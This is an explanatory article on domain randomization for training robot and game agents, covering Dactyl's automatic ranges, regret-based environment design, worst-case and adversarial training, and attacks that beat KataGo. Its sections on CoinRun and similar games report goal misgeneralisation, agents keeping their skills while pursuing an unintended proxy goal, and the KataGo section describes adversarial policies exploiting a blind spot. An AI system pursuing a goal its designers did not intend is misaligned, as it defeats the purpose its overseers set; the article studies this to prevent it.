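1. Every range starts as a single value. For the robot's physics, this is the calibrated value.
2. In some episodes, the program picks one parameter at random and sets it to one end of its range. It draws all the others from their ranges as usual.
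3. It records how many successes the policy achieves, in a list kept for that end of that range.
4. When the list is long enough, the program takes the average and empties the list. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves that end outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves that end inwards. Otherwise it leaves the range alone.
5. In the remaining episodes, it draws every parameter from its current range. The policy trains on both kinds of episode.

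Testing at the ends of a range matters because a policy can do well on average over the whole range and still fail at its edges. The two ends move separately, so a range can become lopsided. In the block-turning task, the range for the block's mass ended up at 23 to 179 grams, around an average of 78. However, each test puts only one parameter at its limit, so passing it doesn't show that a policy can cope with several extremes at once.

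The team compared policies on the block-turning task, with 10 trials each on the real hand and 500 in simulation. All the simulated tests used Dactyl's hand-set ranges. The labels from "small" to "XXL" refer to how far the automatic ranges had widened.

| Training ranges | Mean in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
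| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, XL | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, XXL | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The fairest comparison is between the policy trained with hand-set ranges and the one trained with large automatic ranges. They had the same network, computing power and training time (nearly 14 days) and scored about the same in simulation, but the policy trained with automatic ranges had nearly five times as many successes on the real hand. The hand-set ranges were out of date by then, so the result doesn't show that automatic widening beats freshly tuned ranges.

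The steady improvement down the table is harder to interpret because the policies with wider ranges also trained for longer. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of one training run after roughly 0.6, 4.4 and 13.8 days. The XL and XXL policies trained longer still, with more computing power.

Widening the ranges had a similar effect on the network that estimated the cube's position from camera images. Its average orientation error rose from 5.0 to 15.8 degrees on simulated images, because those images became harder, but fell from 8.9 to 7.5 degrees on real ones. A designer who looked only at the simulated errors would have stopped widening the ranges too early.

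### How often the hand solved the cube

For the Rubik's cube, the team gave each policy 10 trials at a fixed sequence of 43 moves, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. To save work, they had the hand scramble a solved cube, which is as difficult as solving it from that scramble. They counted 22 moves as half the sequence.

| Training ranges | How the system sensed the faces' angles | Mean successful moves | Completed half | Completed all |
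|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, XL | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, XXL | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, XXL | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy completed the full sequence in 2 of its 10 trials (20%), and only with a modified cube that measured its face angles. It never finished with cameras alone. Almost every scrambled cube needs fewer than 26 face turns, so the 20% success rate is for an unusually long solution. The 60% rate is for a solution with 15 turns.

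Wider ranges probably aren't the whole reason for the improvement. The XXL ranges were only about 1% wider on average than the XL ones, but the mean number of successful moves rose by half. That increase could be partly chance, because there were so few trials. The best policies had also trained for months, during which the team improved the simulator and changed the network. The cube policy's training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

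### Ranges that nobody believes

By the end of training, gravity in the simulator varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, although it was known to be about 9.8 in OpenAI's laboratory. The range had grown that wide because the policy kept performing well as it expanded.

OpenAI developed automatic domain randomization to cope with uncertainty, since the aim was to make a policy work on one real robot hand. But after the calibrated starting point, the method sets ranges by how well the policy performs, regardless of which values are plausible. A designer would do the same when setting exercises for an agent that might overspecialise. Akkaya and colleagues justify this with their hypothesis that a very varied set of worlds forces a policy with memory to learn how to adapt. A policy that can adjust to strange gravity may also adjust to worn tendons, even though no simulator parameter describes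 them.

The approach could fail to cover the real system if the policy stops improving. For example, if the real friction is well below the calibrated value and the policy can't yet handle slippery cubes, the range will stop short of the true value, even when the engineers strongly suspect that the cube is slippery. The program will also widen the range of a parameter that the engineers have measured perfectly. A designer could combine the two approaches by first making the range cover every plausible value, then widening it further as the policy improves.

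### What excess width costs

Wider ranges can slow training. OpenAI trained new block-turning policies from scratch, each with ranges fixed at one of four widths that the automatic method had reached. The wider the ranges, the longer the policy took to do well in simulated tests. The policy whose ranges grew gradually learned faster than all of them. The team suspects that, with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, a policy starting from scratch would never succeed often enough to learn anything.

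Very wide ranges can make a task impossible. When Chebotar and colleagues tried them for the peg task, many of the simulated worlds had a peg too big for its hole or a rope too short to reach the hole, so training in those worlds was useless at best.

Drawing parameter values evenly from their ranges can make training unstable. Mehta and colleagues did this for eight parameters, including the strength of each motor, while training a simulated four-jointed arm to reach a target. Repeated training runs produced policies that performed very differently on a difficult test. In a puck-pushing task, policies learned useful behaviour early in training and then lost it. The researchers attribute this instability to constantly mixing easy and hard environments, because practice in one can undo what the policy learned in another.

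Chebotar's and Xie's teams both report overly conservative policies. These are a particular risk when a policy can't tell which environment it is in.

### Practising where the agent struggles

An agent that must handle a wide range doesn't have to practise equally on all of it. In LunarLander, Mehta and colleagues found that landing was harder with a weak engine, and agents trained on strengths drawn evenly from 8 to 20 still failed with the weakest engines. Agents trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better over the whole range, including on stronger engines they had never practised with. This narrower training makes sense for preventing overspecialisation, because the skills agents learned in the hard cases also worked in the easy ones. It would be a strange choice if the range represented uncertainty about a real spacecraft, because it leaves out most of the plausible values.

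Designers rarely know in advance which cases are hard, so Active Domain Randomization tries to find them during training. A group of small networks proposes parameter settings, and the agent acts both in simulations with those settings and in a reference simulation with the default ones. Another network, the discriminator, classifies short pieces of each run by which kind of simulation they came from. The proposing networks earn more reward when the discriminator can recognise their simulations, which pushes them towards settings that make the agent behave differently from normal. Training also pushes them to differ from each other, which keeps the settings varied. The agent trains only in the simulations with proposed settings.

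In LunarLander, the method sampled engine strengths almost evenly for the first 650,000 steps. It next concentrated on strong engines until the agent had mastered them, and then moved on to weak ones. The final agent did nearly as well as those trained on the hand-picked range of 8 to 11.

The team also compared Active Domain Randomization with even sampling on two tasks with a small real robot arm, changing the arm's motor strength or the puck's friction by hand. They trained five policies with each method, and each policy attempted 25 targets in every condition. Active Domain Randomization did at least as well as even sampling, and its results varied less. So the method has some value for real robots, even though it uses no measurements from them.

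Its weakness is that different behaviour isn't necessarily bad. A lander with a weak engine should fire it for longer, and a discriminator may detect this difference even when every landing is perfect. The method also doesn't distinguish difficult worlds from impossible ones. When the team first let engine strength go down to 6, the proposing networks concentrated on engines too weak for a safe landing, and the agent learned useless behaviour. The researchers noticed the lopsided sampling and raised the lower limit. They count this warning sign as an advantage, since uniform sampling would have included the same impossible worlds without drawing attention to them.

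### Choosing environments by regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, avoid impossible worlds by looking at *regret*, the difference between the best return that any policy could achieve in a world and the return the agent gets there:

$$\text{regret}(\theta,\xi)=\max_{\theta'}J(\theta',\xi)-J(\theta,\xi)$$

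This is the sim-to-real gap formula, applied to a simulated world instead of the real one. Suppose a lander has the following scores.

| Engine strength | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| 9 | 220 | 60 | 160 |
| 15 | 250 | 240 | 10 |

A program that searches for the highest regret chooses an engine strength of 9, where the agent has the most room to improve. If it searched for the agent's lowest score instead, it would choose 6, where there is nothing to learn because every lander crashes. Regret is low there and also in worlds the agent has already mastered, so the choice changes as the agent learns.

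The best possible score is usually unknown, so the method uses a second agent's score as an estimate. A third network designs the environments and earns reward according to how far the second agent outscores the first, which trains it to build environments that are hard for the first agent but that the second can solve. The estimate fails when an environment is solvable but too hard for both agents, because their scores are equally bad and the estimated regret is zero.

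Regret suits the generality use, in which the designer wants an agent without serious weaknesses. It can be the wrong criterion when the range represents a belief about one real world. In the earlier example, policy A earns 10 on rough floors and 0 on slippery ones, while policy B earns 6 on both. If these are the only two policies available, A's highest regret is 6, on slippery floors, and B's is 4, on rough ones, so minimising the highest regret means choosing B. But if engineers are 80% sure that the real floor is rough, A has an expected reward of 8 and B only 6. Training on slippery floors more than 40% of the time would make the robot learn B, and the engineers would lose a quarter of the reward they could have expected. They might still prefer B if a single fall would break the robot.

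## What does randomisation leave unprotected?

Even well-chosen ranges leave some failures possible. The simulator may lack an effect that matters on the real machine, or something the designer kept constant in training may later change. A policy with a high average score can also fail badly in rare worlds.

### Physics with no parameter to vary

Randomising a simulator's parameters produces only worlds that its equations allow. Suppose the simulator doesn't model the battery's voltage dropping under load, and a legged robot needs 95% of its motors' full torque to jump a gap. If the real voltage falls by 15% during take-off, the torque falls by 15% too, and the robot fails to clear the gap.

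An engineer whose simulator doesn't model the battery might randomise motor strength between 80% and 100%, choosing a new value for each episode. That range includes the 85% to which the real motors drop during a jump, but in simulation their strength stays constant throughout each episode. Memory could make failure more likely, because a policy that had learned to estimate motor strength from its first few steps would estimate full strength on the real robot and attempt a jump that the weakened motors couldn't power.

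Aljalbout and colleagues give many other examples of missing physics. Robot limbs bend and vibrate under load, but simulators usually treat them as rigid. Wear changes the stiffness and slack of the joints, so a policy that transfers well at first may get worse as the robot ages. When a task involves people, simulators tend to replace them with simple agents that move in set patterns and react in basic ways. Varying these agents' walking speed doesn't make them behave like people, and a policy may learn to exploit their predictability.

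Missing physics is mainly a problem for the uncertainty use, because Dota and Go agents train in the real game.

### Random forces as a substitute

A designer who can't model an effect can sometimes imitate its consequences by pushing the simulated robot at random. OpenAI did this when training Dactyl, but its ablation didn't separate the pushes from the other effects it imitated. *Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) compared several transfer methods on real robots and found that random forces alone worked as well as randomising the simulator's physical parameters or training a policy with memory.

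This result is less surprising because a wrong parameter can act like an extra force. If the simulated friction is too low, the real object slows down sooner than the simulated one, as it would if the friction were right and something were pushing against it. Many errors in a simulator's equations have the same effect, so a policy that can recover from pushes can often recover from these errors too.

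The pushes have to last as long as the missing force does, however. Suppose the simulator omits a constant force f on an object of mass m, and each time step lasts Δt. If nothing corrects the error, then after n steps the object's velocity is wrong by

$$\frac{n f\,\Delta t}{m}$$

Now suppose the designer adds an independent random push at every step, with standard deviation σ. The pushes partly cancel, so they typically change the velocity by only

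$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma\,\Delta t}{m}$$

Over 100 steps, random pushes as strong as the missing force have only a tenth of its effect. Making them ten times stronger would match that effect, but would also shake the robot violently at every step and might teach it to move too cautiously.

A better solution is to add a force that stays the same for a whole episode and changes between episodes. *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization* (Campanaro et al., 2022) combined random forces at every step with a random offset to the motors' torques that stayed constant for each episode. The offset helped policies cope better with changes in the robot's mass, which also affect every step in the same direction. The policies transferred to two kinds of real four-legged robot.

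Random forces are therefore a good substitute for a missing effect that is limited in size, resembles a push, and leaves the policy able to correct the error. They wouldn't have helped the jumping robot, because a motor at its limit has no torque left for a correction. They are also a poor imitation of obstacles, such as the screw hole that caught Dactyl's block, and of people's decisions.

### The coin that moved

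A designer may leave constant something that the simulator could vary. In CoinRun, the game that Cobbe and colleagues used to count how many levels an agent needs, the coin is always at the right-hand end. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

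The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes collecting it by accident on the way. A later version of the paper calls this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designer didn't intend. The team counted more ordinary failures, such as falling into a pit, separately.

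Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent missed the coin in 40.9% of them. A simple program that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, missed it in 44.5%. The coin often lies in the agent's path, so an agent can collect it more than half the time without aiming for it. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent reached the end and kept jumping against the wall, with the coin in plain view behind it.

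To test what their agent had learned instead, Koch and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. In all 114 trials in which the agent got that far, it walked through the wall and kept going right. It did so even though a second network, used in training to predict future reward, had its highest prediction just before the wall. The agent therefore hadn't learned to go to the wall either, and its behaviour was well described as "move right".

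They found similar failures in three other games.

| In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the top right corner |
| A yellow gem gives the reward | A yellow star and a red gem | Almost always went to the star |
| Twice as many chests as keys, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest |

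The yellow gem has no obviously correct generalisation, because nothing in training showed whether its colour or its shape mattered. The keys, by contrast, never gave any reward themselves, but collecting every key it could find was a good strategy for the agent in training, because keys were scarce and it needed one for each chest.

### Why 100,000 levels weren't enough

CoinRun's generator varies the platforms, enemies and obstacles, and 100,000 levels is more than enough to teach an agent to handle new ones. The moved coin still caused trouble because none of this variety distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end. If J_coin is a policy's expected return when the coin gives the reward, and J_end its return when reaching the end does, then in every training level

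$$J_{\text{coin}}(\theta,\xi)=J_{\text{end}}(\theta,\xi)$$

For any given policy, the averages over any number of these levels are also equal. Reinforcement learning uses only the reward, which doesn't favour a policy that seeks the coin over one that runs right. Which one the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn with its network and learning algorithm. Koch and colleagues suggest that running right was easier because it takes only one simple kind of action.

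To separate the two goals, they trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The agents ran past the coin less often as this share increased, and 2% was already enough to make a large difference. At 2%, an agent that always ran right would lose less than 1% of its average reward, because it would miss somewhat less than half of the moved coins.

The coin doesn't have to appear everywhere in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which Rohin Shah co-wrote, reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level coped with coins anywhere in the level when tested. Shah's rule calls for a lot of variation in the feature that changes, but in CoinRun a little variation in the coin's position was enough. Varying everything else a great deal did not help.

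In both of its uses, domain randomization can leave an agent unprotected against factors that weren't varied in training. In robotics, Park and Lee point out that people choose by hand which factors to vary, so the real world may contain others they didn't foresee. But a robot that works at one bench, with its target always in the same box, loses nothing by learning to go to that spot. The problem is more serious when randomization is meant to prevent overspecialisation, because the agent is supposed to handle unfamiliar situations, and its designer can't list them all.

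### Finding the informative levels by regret

A designer who suspects that the coin's position is causing the problem can move the coin in more levels. If the designer doesn't know which feature to vary, the training program can search for levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret in levels where the coin has moved, so the program should keep choosing those levels.

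Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) compare this approach with ordinary domain randomization in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call the unintended goal, such as reaching the end, the *proxy goal*. A level is *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly at the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose returns lie between 0 and 1.

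An agent that pursues the proxy goal in every level can still score perfectly in the non-distinguishing ones, so it loses at most α on average. Real training never finds exactly the best policy. If it stops at a policy whose average score is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the proxy goal. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing, a policy that scores within 0.01 of the best may still pursue the proxy goal. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible, and whether it happens depends on which policies are easy to learn.

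*Minimax regret* training instead searches for the policy with the lowest maximum regret across all levels. If the policy can see the whole level, it could in principle act optimally in every one, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of this has a regret of at most ε in every level, so it performs within ε of the best possible however common the distinguishing levels are in use.

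This guarantee assumes that the generator can produce the distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. It also weakens when the policy can't observe everything. In the puck example, no single launch speed is right for every value of friction, so some regret is unavoidable. Minimax regret therefore offers less protection when randomisation is used to cope with uncertain simulator parameters, because the important parameters are usually hidden from the policy.

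### Regret against plain randomisation

The team tested the idea in three small maze games based on games from Koch's team. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the agent may learn to look for the dish. The third involves keys and chests. Ordinary domain randomization drew levels directly from a generator with a chosen share of distinguishing levels.

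They compared it with two methods that search for levels with high regret. *Robust prioritized level replay* samples levels from the same generator, stores those where the agent's estimated regret is highest, and trains the agent on them repeatedly. *ACCEL* also makes small random changes to the stored levels and keeps the new versions with high regret.

| Game | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed | Results of searching for regret |
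|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Worked at shares too low for domain randomization |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | The best version worked at much lower shares, but one did worse than domain randomization |

Domain randomization needed a share of up to 10%, compared with the 2% that had been enough in CoinRun, so no single share is safe for every game. Training for much longer made domain randomization slightly more robust in the dish game.

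The best version was ACCEL with exact regrets. It avoided the wrong goal in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. But it used a separate program that solved each maze to find the best possible score, and most real tasks have no such program. The practical versions estimated the best possible score from the highest score the agent had achieved in that level.

This estimate was inaccurate in the third game. When chests are rare, an agent seldom gets a high score by chance, so the best score on record is too low and the level seems to offer little room for improvement. ACCEL therefore gave the agent too little practice on the levels that would have taught it to stop hoarding keys, and did worse than plain randomisation.

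Searching for high-regret levels also can't find levels that don't exist. When there were no distinguishing levels, the methods failed unless ACCEL's random changes could create some, for example by moving the cheese. The original CoinRun generator never moved the coin, so a search through its levels would not have found one where the coin was elsewhere. Someone still has to build a simulator in which the coin can move, even if nobody has to know that its position matters.

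If that isn't possible, the missing information has to come from the environment where the agent will work. Armstrong and colleagues gave their agent images from 50 levels with moved coins, but no rewards. Their algorithm proposed two possible goals that fitted the training data, and a person would then choose the right one by comparing two pictures. After more training on that goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% before. Without the choice, it tried to achieve both goals and collected the coin in 65.4% of levels. This is a promising way to resolve the ambiguity, but the algorithm is proprietary and the paper tests it only on CoinRun.

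### When a good average hides rare failures

Domain randomization maximises average reward across simulated worlds, so it can produce a policy that fails badly in a few worlds but does slightly better in the rest. Suppose a delivery drone meets strong gusts in 5% of simulated worlds. A fast policy earns 10 in ordinary weather but crashes in the gusts and earns 0, so it averages 9.5. A careful policy earns 8 in every world. Training therefore favours the fast policy, despite the crashes.

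Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, train on the worst cases instead:

1. Draw a batch of worlds and run one episode in each.
2. Keep the fraction ε of episodes with the lowest returns and discard the rest.
3. Update the policy using only the episodes that remain.

This amounts to maximising

$$J_{\varepsilon}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,J(\theta,\xi)\;\middle|\;J(\theta,\xi)\le q_{\varepsilon}(\theta)\,\right]$$

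where q_ε is the return that the policy fails to exceed in a fraction ε of worlds. (With one episode per world, the lowest returns also reflect bad luck within an episode.) Setting ε to 1 gives ordinary domain randomization, and smaller values put more weight on failures.

| Fraction of worst worlds counted | Fast drone | Careful drone |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.5 | 8 |
| Worst half | 9 | 8 |
| Worst fifth | 7.5 | 8 |
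| Worst tenth | 5 | 8 |

The preferred policy changes when ε falls below a quarter. The right value of ε depends on how much average performance the designer would give up to avoid a crash, which simulation cannot determine.

*EPOpt* tested the method on simulated walking machines, training on all episodes at first and then only on the worst tenth. A one-legged hopper trained this way coped with a wide range of body masses, whereas policies trained for a single mass often failed at others. When training varied friction and joint properties but not mass, the hopper still coped with a fairly wide range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass varied too. Preparing for bad cases therefore gave some protection against a factor that training had not varied.

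### Training against an adversary

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replaced random disturbances with an opponent. A second network pushes the simulated robot and earns reward when the robot does badly. The two networks take turns to learn, so the pushes keep changing to exploit the robot's current weaknesses. If φ stands for the adversary's weights, the aim is

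$$\max_{\theta}\min_{\phi}\ J(\theta,\phi)$$

An adversary can find a damaging series of pushes that random forces would almost never produce, such as steady pushes in one direction that don't cancel out. In simulated walking and balancing tasks, robots trained against an adversary coped better with new masses and friction than robots trained without one, although neither property had varied in training. The designers still had to decide where the adversary could push and how hard, since an adversary with unlimited strength would knock over any robot.

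As in LunarLander, impossible worlds distort training for any method that uses only the lowest score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximising the worst score can also lead to goal misgeneralisation when some levels allow only low scores. *EPOpt* is less extreme, but if a tenth of its worlds were impossible, it could end up training only on those.

Worlds where every policy does equally badly don't affect which policy minimax regret selects. Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimax regret will select a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and every outcome is a clear success or a clear failure, with a wider gap between the two than within either. Under the same conditions, domain randomization and worst-case training may not select such a policy.

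A good average can hide rare failures, and this affects the two uses differently. For a robot, rare failures matter mainly when a single one would be very expensive. Rare problems usually stay rare, because nothing in the physical world is searching for the policy's weaknesses. In a game, a human opponent can find a rare situation in which the agent fails and then bring it about every time.

### How weak players beat KataGo

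KataGo trained on varied boards, rules and openings and became far stronger than any human at Go, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that it still had a serious weakness. The researchers trained an attacking program by having it play repeatedly against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning. The attacker won more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched enough moves ahead to play at a superhuman level.

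Human amateurs could beat the attackers at Go. The most successful attacker lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond until it was too late to save the ring. The trick also worked against other strong Go programs, and a skilled human player learned it and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Self-play had done little to correct this mistake in KataGo. If such a ring decided one self-play game in 10,000, misjudging every ring would barely change the program's average result. But an opponent who can create a ring in nearly every game can use the same mistake to win nearly every time. Randomising openings and rules makes training more varied, but rings stay rare unless someone thinks to add positions that contain them.

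The natural defence is to add the attacks to training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others, then trained a new attacker against each defended program.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks, chosen by hand | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
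| Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer | 78% |

Each program faced its own attacker, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. Some defences stopped the attacks researchers already knew about, but none withstood the new ones. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring, so training against some versions had not protected the programs from the others.
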